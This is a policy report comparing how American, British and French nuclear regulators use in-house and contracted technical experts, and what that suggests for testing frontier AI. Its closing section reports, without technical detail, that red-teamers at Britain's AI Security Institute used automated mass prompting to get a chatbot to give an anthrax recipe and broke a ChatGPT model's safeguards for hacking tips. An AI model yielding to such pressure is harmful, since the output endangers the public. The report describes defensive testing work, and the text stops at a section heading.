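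Competition between suppliers might help keep the laboratories honest. Uršič and colleagues note that regulators with an internal support unit make up for its lack of competitors partly by buying outside help. In 2009, though, the NRC seldom made the laboratories compete for its work. The auditors judged that 20 of the 38 written justifications they read did not show why a laboratory was the better choice, and in 32 they found no sign that staff had considered a commercial firm. The NRC also did not receive the results of audits of the laboratories' spending, because its agreement with the Energy Department did not cover them, so it could not be sure that its payments were proper.

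The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended that staff research the market, record their reasons and have someone from the contracts division review them. The 2017 directive includes versions of all three. They probably made the NRC a more careful buyer, but each adds a step before the laboratory can start work. For the cladding tests, the NRC would have to research the market, justify its choice of laboratory, estimate the cost, check for conflicts, obtain a proposal and negotiate it.

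The NRC can shorten this process in two ways. It can settle the general terms once in an enterprisewide agreement and then issue an order for each task. In an emergency, the NRC and the laboratory can sign an agreement and start work while the laboratory is still preparing its proposal, and the NRC writes its justification afterwards. The directive rules out the emergency route if poor planning is the only reason for the hurry.

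### Fewer people to judge the work

Buying expertise may also leave a regulator with too little of its own. When the NRC doesn't know enough about a technical area, the directive recommends a statement of work that specifies the outcome and leaves the method to the laboratory. This is practical, but it means the NRC relies on the laboratory's judgement where it is least able to question it. This doesn't prove that contracting has weakened the NRC's staff, who might have lost expertise for other reasons, including pay and a shrinking workforce.

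In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates new reactors, held a private workshop for former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that participants worried about a "brain drain" and blamed inflexible pay, slow hiring and a shortage of senior posts for technical specialists. This was a small group, but employee surveys also suggest a problem. The NRC ranked first among the best federal agencies to work for between 2007 and 2010, but in 2023 it came 23rd out of 26 medium-sized agencies.

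The workforce is shrinking. The figures below come from the NRC's budget request, except for the last row, which is an estimate. Judging by the budget line for supervisors and support staff, each employee in the NRC's programme for operating reactors costs roughly $235,000 a year. Subtracting that amount for each researcher leaves an approximate figure for outside work.

| | 2025 (actual) | 2026 (enacted) | 2027 (requested) |
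|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff, full-time equivalent | 2,809 | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Research on operating reactors | $45.0 million | $42.6 million | $36.0 million |
| Research on new reactors | $20.4 million | $19.1 million | $14.7 million |
| Staff on reactor research | 163 | 156 | 134 |
| Estimated outside spending on reactor research | $27 million | $25 million | $19 million |

On this estimate, about two-fifths of the reactor research budget goes outside the agency, including to national laboratories, companies and universities. The 2027 request would cut this outside spending by about a quarter and the number of researchers by about a seventh, so the NRC would lose some of its suppliers' work and some of the people who can judge it.

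Several policy changes lie behind the cuts. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, and a second executive order of May 2025 required it to rewrite its regulations and work to fixed deadlines. In response to the Act, the commissioners adopted a new mission statement in January 2025, which describes the NRC as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The AEC's critics had wanted a regulator that did not use such language. In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganization to speed up decisions and merge functions. Ho Nieh, its chairman since January, has been overseeing these reforms, according to the opening statement at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026). The NRC Office of the Inspector General listed reforming regulation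 while preserving its integrity first among the agency's challenges for 2026.

The NRC is making some effort to train successors. Its 2027 budget request includes about $1.7 million more so that it can run its apprenticeship programme for new regulators every year, but no money for a university programme that received $12.4 million in 2026.

The commissioners have also told staff to narrow their research on advanced reactors and move people into licensing, where more applications are due. The NRC lists computer modelling, cyber security and instrumentation among the areas affected. The new schedules give reviewers 12 or 18 months for many applications. Experiments like Argonne's take years, so the NRC has to commission them before the application arrives. It proposes to cut the budget for that early research, among other budgets.

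## Britain's nuclear regulator: its own inspectors and hired specialists

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, buys much less of its technical work than the NRC does. In the year to March 2026 it spent £76.5 million on its own staff and £3.6 million on technical support contractors, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Outside research and other support cost another £2.6 million. In the last five years, technical support has never exceeded 3.5 percent of ONR's operating expenditure.

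ONR is therefore an integrated regulator that keeps some specialists on call. In principle, this combines the strengths of two models, because judgement stays in-house and ONR pays for extra analysis only when it needs it. How well this works in practice depends largely on who the inspectors and suppliers are.

### Goals instead of rules

British law makes whoever creates a risk responsible for managing it. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a company must take a safety measure unless the cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Engineers call this keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The regulator sets the goal and the company decides how to meet it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) contrasts this with the more detailed rules that the United States has traditionally used. The US emergency cooling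 rule, for example, limits how much the fuel cladding may oxidize in an accident. A British applicant would have to justify its own limit, though it might well choose the American one.

The company makes its argument in a safety case, a set of documents in which it identifies the hazards, explains how it controls them and argues that the remaining risks are ALARP. It writes the safety case mainly for its own use and has to update it whenever the plant changes significantly.

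ONR's inspectors specialize in disciplines such as civil engineering, control systems, human factors and fault studies (the analysis of what a reactor does when something goes wrong). They judge a safety case against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which include nine numerical targets for radiation doses and accident risks. More detailed guides cover each discipline. The inspectors check samples rather than every calculation. If they find the case inadequate, ONR can withhold permission to build or operate. It can also order a company to shut down a dangerous operation, and it can prosecute.

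Under this system the regulator doesn't have to write a rule for every new design, but it needs very good inspectors. Without a detailed rule to point to, an inspector who tells a company that its argument is weak has to know enough to defend that view against the people who designed the reactor. A regulator of frontier AI would be in the same position, because nobody has yet agreed on rules detailed enough to check a model against.

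### Two reactor designs

A reactor vendor can ask the British regulators to examine its design before anyone has chosen a site. This voluntary process, the Generic Design Assessment, needs the energy secretary's approval and has three steps: setting up the work, assessing the fundamentals of the design, and examining it in detail. ONR assesses safety and security, while the environmental regulators assess waste and discharges. A vendor that completes all three steps still needs a licence for each site.

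The French-designed EPR went through this process between 2007 and 2012, and EDF is now building two of them at Hinkley Point in Somerset. The design came from a plant at Flamanville in Normandy, which has two separate systems to control and protect the reactor. These systems differ enough to satisfy French regulations, but the British regulators were not satisfied, partly because both are computer-based and might fail for the same reason. The regulators hired contractors to review parts of the control systems in detail, but their own inspectors directed the reviews and decided whether the systems were adequate.

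EDF responded with a third system that uses no computers. It needed 76 more equipment cabinets in each of the two units and control panels twice the size. EDF also had to add two floors to the buildings that house the safety equipment to fit extra air conditioning. Fingleton reports that the new system took more than a decade to design and that these changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost. He uses the case to show how expensive national differences can be. He doesn't estimate how much safer the third system makes the plant, so the case doesn't show whether the inspectors were wrong.

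ONR is now in the detailed step of assessing a small modular reactor from Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company that entered the process in 2022. ONR budgeted £8.0 million for technical support across all its work in 2025–26 but spent less than half of it. It had expected to hire more help with design assessments. ONR attributes the underspend to the timing of the programmes, the advice it turned out to need, and the use of its own staff instead. It says the assessments hardly suffered. The division between contracted and in-house work is therefore not fixed. ONR can keep an analysis in-house if it has inspectors available, which a regulator with only a few project managers couldn't do.

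### What ONR buys, and from whom

ONR buys most of its outside technical work through a framework contract with preselected suppliers. It pays for expert assessments to support its decisions and for access to specialist software and models, according to ONR's *New technical services framework* (2022). For example, a contractor can recalculate an accident with a different computer code from the one the vendor used. ONR also wanted the previous framework to provide "niche skill sets" that it did not keep on staff, World Nuclear News reported in *UK regulator appoints technical support providers*.

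The current framework has three parts, called lots. The figures below come from a freedom of information response by ONR (2026) and run to 1 December 2025. The values include VAT.

| Lot | Suppliers | Contracts | Value | Largest supplier's share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactor core physics and fault studies | GRS, Tractebel, ESRC | 7 | £2.9 million | GRS, 89% |
| 2. Civil engineering and external hazards | Arup, Mott MacDonald, ESRC | 9 | £2.0 million | Arup, 76% |
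| 3. Other specialist engineering, from chemistry to human factors | Frazer-Nash, TÜV SÜD, ESRC | 24 | £3.5 million | Frazer-Nash, 50% |

The total of £8.4 million over about three years is roughly £2.7 million a year. ONR had expected to need more, since the 2022 tender notice valued the framework at £18 million over four years.

For each job, ONR can either hold a small competition among the suppliers in the lot or buy directly from one of them. One contract under the previous framework was worth £183,354, according to a notice from ONR (2020). Bidding closed on 19 September 2019 and the contract started six weeks later, on 1 November. ONR had set up that framework, which took about 18 months, before it knew what the job would be.

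Hiring specialists through a framework divided into lots works if the buyer can predict which kinds of expert it will need. Reactor disciplines change slowly, and ONR has planned a replacement framework that would start in November 2026 and could last eight years. An AI testing body that copied this approach would have to guess which skills would matter over a similar period, or rewrite its lots much more often.

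There is less competition than the number of suppliers suggests. Three companies bid for Lot 1 and three for Lot 2, and all of them won places. Five bid for Lot 3, of which two failed the initial selection and the other three won places. ESRC has a place in every lot but has received only 5 percent of the money.

Contractors are also expensive. Their average rates, presumably daily, run from £383 for the most junior grade to £1,918 for the most senior, and a middle-grade specialist in Lot 3 costs £1,248. ONR's more than 600 employees cost on average no more than about £127,000 a year each, or a little under £600 per working day. The comparison is rough because ONR's average includes administrators and leaves out the cost of offices and computers. Still, it suggests that a hired specialist costs about twice as much per day as an employee. Paying the higher rate makes sense for a few weeks'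 work on an unusual problem but not for work that the regulator does all year.

### Who signs, and who else employs the supplier

ONR treats a contractor's report as evidence and makes the decision itself, partly because Parliament gave the powers to ONR. A company that disagrees with an inspector can take the matter to more senior staff and appeal against a regulatory decision. An appeal would be hard if the decision had been made by a consultant who had since left the job.

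The other reason is that a contractor usually answers a narrow question. A contractor may find that a calculation underestimates the temperature of a pipe by a few degrees. The inspector has to decide whether that matters, given everything else in the safety case, and whether fixing it would cost far more than the improvement is worth. Fingleton complains that inspectors, and the experts they subcontract assessments to, sometimes concentrate on minor details and lose sight of the whole project. An inspector who simply passes on a contractor's comments gives the company a list of objections without the judgement it is paying for.

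Contractors may also have other customers. The NRC asks its laboratories about this before signing an agreement. British procurement law deals mainly with the interests of the people who award a contract, so ONR has to use its contract terms to find out whom else a supplier works for. It must then decide whether the connection is serious enough to choose another supplier. Each lot has three suppliers, so ruling out two would leave no competition.

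Such conflicts are likely, because the engineering consultancies Arup, Mott MacDonald and Frazer-Nash also work for the nuclear industry, and Tractebel belongs to Engie, which has run Belgium's reactors. In the defence sector, Fingleton found that both the regulator and the companies it oversees hire contractors to work on safety cases. He describes consultancies that benefit from complexity and have little incentive to finish quickly. He gives no figures to support this criticism of their motives, but a consultant who helps one client write long documents and another check them does profit from the length.

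GRS (Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit), Germany's external TSO, has received 89 percent of the money in Lot 1. ONR therefore buys most of its outside analysis in the discipline most central to reactor safety from another country's separate expert agency. GRS has less reason than a British consultancy to worry about offending EDF or Rolls-Royce. But Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, and ONR has no say in how long the German government will pay to keep a large staff of reactor analysts.

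### A public corporation paid for by its licensees

Until 2014, Britain's nuclear inspectors worked for the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. The Energy Act 2013 created the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as a separate body, and it became a public corporation in April 2014. ONR now has its own board, accounts and workforce, and it can borrow from its sponsoring department to pay for capital investment.

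ONR gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, which paid £98.5 million of its £105.5 million income in 2025–26. It charges for its inspectors' time, so a site with more problems pays more. When a company's work requires a technical support contract, ONR bills that company for it at cost. Slovenia's licence holder also pays for its assessments, but it chooses the assessor itself. In Britain ONR chooses the contractor and sets the questions, so the company has much less influence over the findings.

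Charging fees protects the regulator from some of the pressure on public spending. The NRC also recovers most of its costs in fees, but Congress still decides each year how much it can spend. The waste research centre in Texas was affected when Congress stopped paying for a programme.

A different weakness of the British system is that ONR can bill only what it spends, so it can't build up reserves to invest in new skills. It can recover the cost of research, training and international work from industry only if the work relates to technologies it already regulates, and it depends on government money for anything else. The energy department paid for ONR to work on high-temperature gas reactors, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is paying for it to prepare for nuclear-powered ships. Fingleton recommended a larger grant and a right to earn and reinvest a surplus, and ONR is reviewing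 its funding. These funding limits would be a more serious problem for an AI testing body, because so much of its work is learning about systems that didn't exist the year before.

ONR also answers to a government department. It inherited DWP as its sponsor from the Health and Safety Executive, and many people told Fingleton that this was an anomaly because DWP has no other interest in nuclear regulation. The obvious alternative was the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which has a strong interest in building reactors. Some feared that the move would compromise ONR's independence, and Fingleton's team made no recommendation. The government moved sponsorship to the energy department on 1 August 2026. ONR says that the change transfers only administrative sponsorship, including assurance and governance, and no policy functions. ONR keeps its legal power to decide on safety, but the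 department that promotes nuclear power now oversees its governance. This is a weaker version of the link between promotion and regulation that Congress cut in 1974.

### The taskforce of 2025

In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, and he later appointed Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead it. In its interim report that August, the taskforce called the system "not fit for purpose", according to World Nuclear News' *Taskforce calls for reforms to UK nuclear regulation*. The taskforce made 47 recommendations in its final report in November.

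The taskforce found that regulators were too numerous and too cautious, and that they and the industry had too few experienced people. It thought inexperience contributed to the caution, because people who lack confidence in their own judgement tend to ask for one more safety measure. It also thought that British companies had stopped arguing with the regulator. One company said it had not used modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it believed the regulator would not like it, though the regulator said that nobody had asked.

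Stories like this suggest that goal-setting can turn into rule-following without anyone intending it. ONR wrote its assessment guides for inspectors, but companies use them as a checklist because copying the guide is safer than defending an alternative. These stories are hard to check because the taskforce left out the sources for its case studies so that people would speak openly. The taskforce also took the government's commitment to new nuclear power as its starting point.

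The taskforce criticised some regulators for contracting out much of their assessment work, which it said weakens direct scrutiny. Its main example was the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, a unit of the Ministry of Defence that has no legal powers of its own and relies heavily on contractors. ONR spends too little on technical support for the same criticism to apply. The taskforce proposed merging the defence regulator into ONR, partly so that the defence regulator's staff could draw on ONR's specialists in fields such as core physics and seismic analysis and hire fewer consultants.

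It also wanted regulators to move faster, deciding within two years whether a new design is acceptable and licensing it within another year, while relying much more on assessments by trusted foreign regulators. A five-member commission, normally chaired by ONR's chief inspector, would have the final say on major decisions by any of the nuclear regulators. Until Parliament could create the commission, ONR would act as lead regulator on projects involving several regulators. In both roles, ONR would have to weigh matters such as planning and wildlife that its inspectors have never had to judge.

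The government accepted all of the recommendations and aims to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. ONR (2025) welcomed the findings and told World Nuclear News that it was ready to remove "any unnecessary burden" while maintaining rigorous safety standards (*Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*). It held the first lead-regulator meeting in March 2026. It has used AI to shorten its inspection and assessment guides by an average of 36 percent and has revised its Safety Assessment Principles. It is waiting for a government panel to report on how much risk is tolerable before it consults the public on the revised principles. ONR admits that it has more to do to concentrate its inspections on the greatest risks.

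### One pool of experts

ONR's record is some evidence that a regulator can combine its own judgement with analysis it buys. In 2025–26 it needed fewer contractors than planned, and its own staff did some of the work, apparently without much delay. It has enough inspectors to specify an analysis and to disagree with the result.

The arrangement is vulnerable to staff shortages, though, because inspectors and contractors come from the same pool of people. The taskforce estimated that the British nuclear industry needs about 40,000 recruits in five years, and it expects critical shortages of nuclear engineers and safety case experts. If a regulator can't recruit enough of them, its suppliers will probably be short of them too, and the suppliers' most experienced people may be working for the company whose reactor the regulator is assessing. ONR reduced its workforce in 2025–26 sooner than it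 had forecast, while it was assessing several new designs. Contractors can help it through a busy year, but they can't replace inspectors for long, because ONR's own staff still have to judge the contractors' work.

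## France's separate nuclear expert institute and its 2025 merger

ONR keeps its experts and decision-makers in one organization, but France separated them for more than twenty years. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) regulated nuclear sites, and the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) supplied most of the technical analysis. The two merged into one authority on 1 January 2025. The merger is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the separate-agency model.

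### Out of the atomic energy commission

France once had a problem similar to the one that led Congress to break up the AEC. Michaël Mangeon, a researcher at the University of Lyon, explained in franceinfo's *Sûreté nucléaire* (2023) that the regulator was a small office inside the industry ministry. It got its technical advice partly from the health ministry and partly from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), which developed French reactors.

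The 1986 Chernobyl accident discredited the health ministry's side of this arrangement. Pierre Pellerin, who ran its radiation service, maintained without offering scientific proof that France was too far from Ukraine for the plume to affect anyone's health. Jacques Repussard, a former head of IRSN, recalled that people in Strasbourg could still shop at the market while Germans across the border in Kehl couldn't buy salad. A 1998 report called for independence and transparency, and in 2001 parliament took the safety specialists out of the CEA and joined them with the radiation protection experts in IRSN. A 2006 law made ASN an independent authority.

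In 2023, IRSN had about 1,700 employees on private-law contracts and ASN had about 500 civil servants, according to franceinfo. The merged authority, ASNR, began with €380 million for 2025, including income from its own activities, according to its slides (ASNR, 2025). That is about €100 million more than the IAEA's 2015 survey reported for IRSN alone, which roughly indicates ASN's share.

### A request, an opinion, a decision

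Safety files usually came from an operator, most often EDF, the state-owned company that runs the French power reactors. If EDF wanted to modify a plant, it sent a file to ASN, which asked IRSN for an opinion. IRSN's staff sent EDF questionnaires, visited the plant and wrote an opinion with recommendations, as François Jeffroy, a union representative at the institute, explained in Reporterre's *Sûreté nucléaire* (2023). ASN then made the decision.

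Jeffroy gave the example of a plant in a heatwave, when the temperature in some rooms passes 50°C. IRSN would advise on whether the materials could stand the heat. ASN would consider that advice along with other matters, such as the security of the electricity supply. The experts could give the technical answer without worrying about blackouts, and ASN had to take responsibility for any compromise.

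IRSN wrote 200 to 300 opinions a year, according to Olivier Dubois, a board member of the merged authority. He gave the figure at a hearing of OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology (OPECST, *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur*, 2025). In 2024, the last year of the old system, IRSN sent ASN 399 pieces of work, including 179 formal opinions.

IRSN published its results before ASN decided. This drew public attention to the experts' findings and obliged ASN to take more account of them, according to Révolution Énergétique's *ASNR* (2025). But IRSN released its opinions in batches, and Dubois said it did not intend to publish all of them. Some dealt with narrow requests, such as an operator asking to depart temporarily from its operating rules. IRSN published the longer reports behind its opinions only for files of major interest, such as nuclear waste.

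The 2006 law brought together officials, experts, local politicians, EDF and residents' groups in an information committee for each plant. IRSN trained members who knew nothing about the subject, including opponents of nuclear power, so they could follow the technical argument.

### Cracks in the emergency cooling pipes

In autumn 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor in western France, EDF found cracks in pipes that deliver emergency cooling water to the core. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in hot water that would otherwise do it little harm. By the end of the year EDF had shut down all four reactors of its most powerful type. In January 2022 IRSN told the press that EDF had found similar damage at a fifth reactor, Penly 1.

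ASN had to decide how quickly EDF should inspect the rest of its 56 reactors. EDF argued that the risk depended largely on the layout of the pipes, which affects the stress in the metal, and ranked its reactors accordingly. In July 2022 ASN, with IRSN advising it, accepted a plan to inspect them all by 2025. In March 2023 ASN announced that EDF had found a crack at Penly 1, 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. EDF had not considered that pipe vulnerable, but workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, which can leave extra stress in the metal. ASN told EDF to revise its plan, and in April accepted a version that gave priority to repaired welds.

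The separate institute gave the public another source of information and gave ASN advisers who did their own research on reactor materials. It did not protect France from a wrong assumption, since ASN accepted EDF's ranking even with the institute advising it.

The separation doesn't seem to have caused much delay either. EDF shut the first reactors without an order from ASN. The outages were long mostly because of the time needed to cut out pipes, examine them in laboratories and fit new ones. They helped push French nuclear output in 2022 to its lowest since 1988, and a quicker exchange between ASN and IRSN would probably have recovered very little of the lost output.

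### The first attempt

On 8 February 2023 IRSN's director general told union representatives, and then staff, that the institute was going to disappear. Under the plan that Reporterre described, ASN would get the institute's expertise, the CEA its research and the defence nuclear safety authority its military work. The official statement, which OPECST quotes, was vaguer and referred to uniting IRSN's technical skills with ASN's while taking account of "synergies" with the other two bodies.

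The government wanted ASN's technical reviews and decisions to go more smoothly, because EDF was planning to extend the lives of its reactors and build six new ones. It gave the heads of ASN, IRSN and the CEA until 20 February to produce a first roadmap, and it added the merger to a nuclear bill that parliament was already debating. In March the lower house voted to keep ASN and IRSN separate. The government, then in a fight over pensions, dropped the merger, according to Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire*.

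The plan would have returned safety research to the CEA, from which parliament had removed it in 2001. Speeding up ASN's decisions did not require this move, and the move made the plan easy for opponents to attack.

### One body or two

A finance committee report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued for more modest changes that were possible without a merger. It said that ASN and IRSN could exchange information more smoothly, particularly on the most technical files, and that ASN could have more say over the funding of the expertise it used. It also called for a clearer division of their duties in an emergency, when the two bodies might give the public different advice.

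The need to pool scarce specialists is a better argument for a merger. Pierre-Marie Abadie, the first president of the merged authority, told OPECST that some groups of specialists, such as those who study social, organizational and human factors in safety, are too small to divide. The engineers who write expert opinions also have the same technical skills as those who prepare decisions. An AI testing body with only a few biosecurity specialists would have a similar reason to keep them in one agency.

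Opponents replied that experts must be independent of the decision-maker. In its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*, the civil service union federation FNEE-CGT called this an internationally recognized principle for health and environmental risks. Left-wing members of the Assemblée nationale argued in an amendment that if experts publish their position before the board starts to consider a file, nobody can alter it afterwards to suit the board.

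This argument is strong, but it supports early publication more directly than it supports a separate institute. Either a merged body or a separate institute could publish its experts' opinions before the regulatory decision or hold them until afterwards. Legal separation matters more when the experts and the regulator disagree about publication, because an institute with its own director general can refuse to wait. In a merged body, the experts work for the same president as the people whose decision they might call into question.

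IRSN's staff feared that safety research would lose out to the new reactors, Révolution Énergétique reported. In a merged body, research has to compete for money with inspections and licence applications, which have deadlines.

Opponents were also suspicious of the motive for the reform. In Boursorama's *Relance du nucléaire*, social scientists see the recent reforms in France, Britain and the United States as different ways to simplify relations between operators and regulators and speed up procedures.

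### The law of May 2024

OPECST revived the merger in July 2023 with *Les conséquences d’une éventuelle réorganisation de l’ASN et de l’IRSN*, a report by lower-house member Jean-Luc Fugit and senator Stéphane Piednoir (2023). This time almost all of IRSN, including its research, would join ASN. The main exceptions were its defence work and the service that supplies radiation workers with dosimeters, which went to the CEA.

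The Senate adopted the bill on 13 February 2024 (Sénat, *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie*, 2024), but it nearly failed again when a committee of the Assemblée nationale struck out the article that created the new authority. The full house restored the article on 12 March, with 62 percent of the 330 members who took part voting in favour and 35 percent against, according to the vote-tracking site Datan (2024). The resulting law, whose title gives its purpose as meeting the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry, created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) (Journal officiel, *Loi n° 2024-450*, 2024).

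Much of the argument in parliament was about publication. In December 2023, the national committee for transparency on nuclear safety asked for the technical evidence behind important decisions to be published before those decisions were made (opinion posted by FNEE-CGT, 2023). In January 2024, the association of local information committees, ANCCLI (2024), proposed a special commission to check the new authority's rules on transparency. The lower house committee instead adopted an amendment by Armand (2024), *Amendement n° CE84*, that left the details to the authority. The law requires publication, but the authority's own board sets the date in its internal rules.

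### Two teams on every file

Those rules, adopted by the board in ASNR's *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025), keep the old sequence of request, opinion and decision inside one organization. The official who coordinates a review discusses the questions with the lead expert, then sends the experts a written request. Nobody on the review team may join the expert team for that file. The manager who approves the final opinion must not have worked on the review or supervised it, and must not be likely to make the decision. The experts can ask for a request if they see a serious problem, or start without one if the stakes justify it. In an emergency, the decision-maker may act before the experts have finished, but must tell both teams first.

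The separation applies file by file, so an engineer can write the expert opinion on one reactor and prepare the decision on another. Maxime Laisney, a left-wing member of the lower house, doubted that people could move back and forth between the two roles. He also thought operators might talk less openly to someone who could be their regulator next month. Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, a member of the board, answered that she and her colleagues had asked the operators, who were not worried because experts and officials already attended the same meetings.

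ASNR now normally publishes an expert opinion at the same time as the decision, though the board can release it earlier, for example to inform a public consultation. Laisney and another member, Dominique Voynet, wanted a deadline for publishing opinions that lead to no decision. Laisney cited vibrations at the new Flamanville reactor, which the public had heard about from the press. Abadie replied that ASNR had not decided how to release such opinions, and that he had kept the details out of the rules because the rules are hard to amend.

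The merger has also made conflicts of interest harder to contain. Until November 2024 Abadie ran the national radioactive waste agency, whose planned underground repository ASNR is now reviewing. He takes no part in decisions about the waste agency, so the other four board members make them. Under the old system he would have had no authority over the experts either, because they worked for IRSN. ASNR also inherited paid services and research contracts from IRSN. Its rules bar managers who can sign such contracts from working on reviews, expert opinions or inspections that concern companies they have signed with.

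### The first two years

Japan also gave up its separate body in March 2014, when its nuclear regulator absorbed its support organization, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization. Germany still relies on a separate organization, GRS.

Expert opinions have continued to appear since the French merger, and ASNR (2025) listed them month by month from January 2025 on the old IRSN website. But the public has lost the interval in which it could read an opinion and press the regulator about it. ASNR has sometimes consulted people early by other means. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on a draft opinion that found no insurmountable obstacle to running EDF's reactors beyond 60 years, as La Gazette France's *Nucléaire* reported. The public has until 2 December to comment before ASNR adopts the final version, but the draft already combines the experts' findings with the board's view.

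Pay is still a problem. About 75 percent of the staff have private-law contracts, and the rest are mostly civil servants, who alone can do certain jobs, such as inspections that involve police powers. The civil servants' unions wanted a guarantee that their share would not shrink. Abadie refused, and they declined to give an opinion on the internal rules. The 2025 budget plans included €15.7 million for pay rises, but France started the year without a budget, and the stopgap arrangements left out some taxes that had funded IRSN. The 2026 budget bill contained no money to bring the two sets of employment terms closer together, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to add €1 million as a start.

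The researchers' worry has proved partly justified. At an OPECST hearing in May 2026, Abadie said that current plans would cut the authority's non-salary budget, which covers running costs and investment, by a quarter over three years, or about €30 million out of €135 million. He expected the cut to fall on research because many other costs were fixed. ASNR would have to postpone replacing equipment such as irradiators, which expose materials to radiation. It had also lost about twenty posts, many of them for postdoctoral researchers. A Senate committee had endorsed the 2026 budget the previous November (Sénat, *L’essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026*, 2025). Opponents of new reactors were the authority's strongest defenders at the hearing. Laisney invited colleagues who had pushed for the merger to use their influence with the government.

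The cut is not clear evidence against merging, since the French state has been short of money and might have cut a separate IRSN's budget too. But IRSN's director could have defended his own research budget, while ASNR's president has to weigh research against the inspectors and licensing staff he also needs.

Much less is known about speed, the government's main reason for the merger. Gupta (2026), the authority's director general, reports in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* that the first year brought new joint support departments, a single emergency centre and a common recruitment policy, but he gives no figures for departures or review times. He lists controlling the length of reviews among the aims for the coming years. Abadie told OPECST in May that the design of EDF's next reactors was much more mature than Flamanville's had been at the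 same stage, but EDF deserves at least some of the credit for that.

The technical staff have hardly merged yet. Until 2026 the reorganization mostly concerned support services such as personnel and communications. ASNR expects the staff representatives' opinion on the new technical departments this autumn, and joining the computer systems will take until the end of 2029. In an opinion on its own resources, ASNR (2026) said it was still taking the steps necessary for stable operation. The legally required scientific council did not start work until June 2026. Its eleven members advise on research and monitor its quality, according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, sicurezza* (2026).

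So if reviews are slow in 2026, or experienced people leave, the cause could be the single organization, the upheaval of creating it, the budget, or the workload from the new reactors. Any improvement would be just as hard to attribute. The change in publication is the exception, because the board chose it and wrote it into the rules. Once the technical departments have settled, comparing the time from request to decision on similar files before and after 2025 would help assess the effect on speed. Foreign regulators are due to review ASNR in 2027, two years before its computer systems are fully joined.

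## AI testing in Britain and the European Union

The French merger put a nuclear regulator and its experts into one body. Britain has experts in frontier AI but no regulator for them to advise, while the European Union has a regulator that buys much of its testing from contractors.

### A testing team inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it employs other staff for policy, operations and strategy. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's total backing at £360 million. AISI's American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million this year.

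AISI probably spends well under half of its budget on pay for technical staff, leaving the rest for other employees, computing, contracts and grants. Even 150 technical staff on the top advertised salary of £145,000 would cost only about £25 million a year, including pension contributions. ONR spends nearly three-quarters of its income on staff. AISI also has priority access to the government's AI supercomputers, a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, so it may be able to use more computing than its budget would buy.

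AISI's researchers study whether models help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards work, whether models behave as their developers intend, and how to control models that don't. They also study whether models could do AI research or copy themselves without help, and how models influence people's opinions. According to the AI Security Institute's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests both closed models and those that anyone can download, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

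A red team runs the safeguard tests. The New York Times describes four of its members trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got hacking tips. The testers tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix the problems and reports back.

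The Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission until a company has corrected its work, but testers at the AI Security Institute have to rely on the company wanting to fix the problem. So far that seems to have worked reasonably well with safeguards, perhaps because developers have their own reasons not to want their chatbots to explain how to make anthrax. It might work less well if the fix meant delaying a profitable model.

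### Access by agreement

Because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, it has to negotiate for each model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper covers outside assessors in general, but AISI also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. If AISI has published nothing about a model, an outsider can't tell whether it found no problem, never received the model, or agreed to keep the results to itself.

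Accounts also differ on how much AISI learns about the models. AISI says that its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their systems. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true, since a company might explain its safeguards but not disclose its training data. Testers who don't know what a model was trained on can't check directly whether it has already seen their questions, so they have to infer what they can from its behaviour.

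AISI has less to work from than ONR, which starts from the company's own safety case. AISI's testers get the model, and perhaps some explanation of it, but no one has to give them an argument that it is safe, so they have to judge it mainly by running it.

One advantage of voluntary access is that developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them. French nuclear operators said that merging experts and regulators did not worry them, but unlike AI developers in Britain, they already had to answer the regulator's questions.

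### What AISI builds and what it buys

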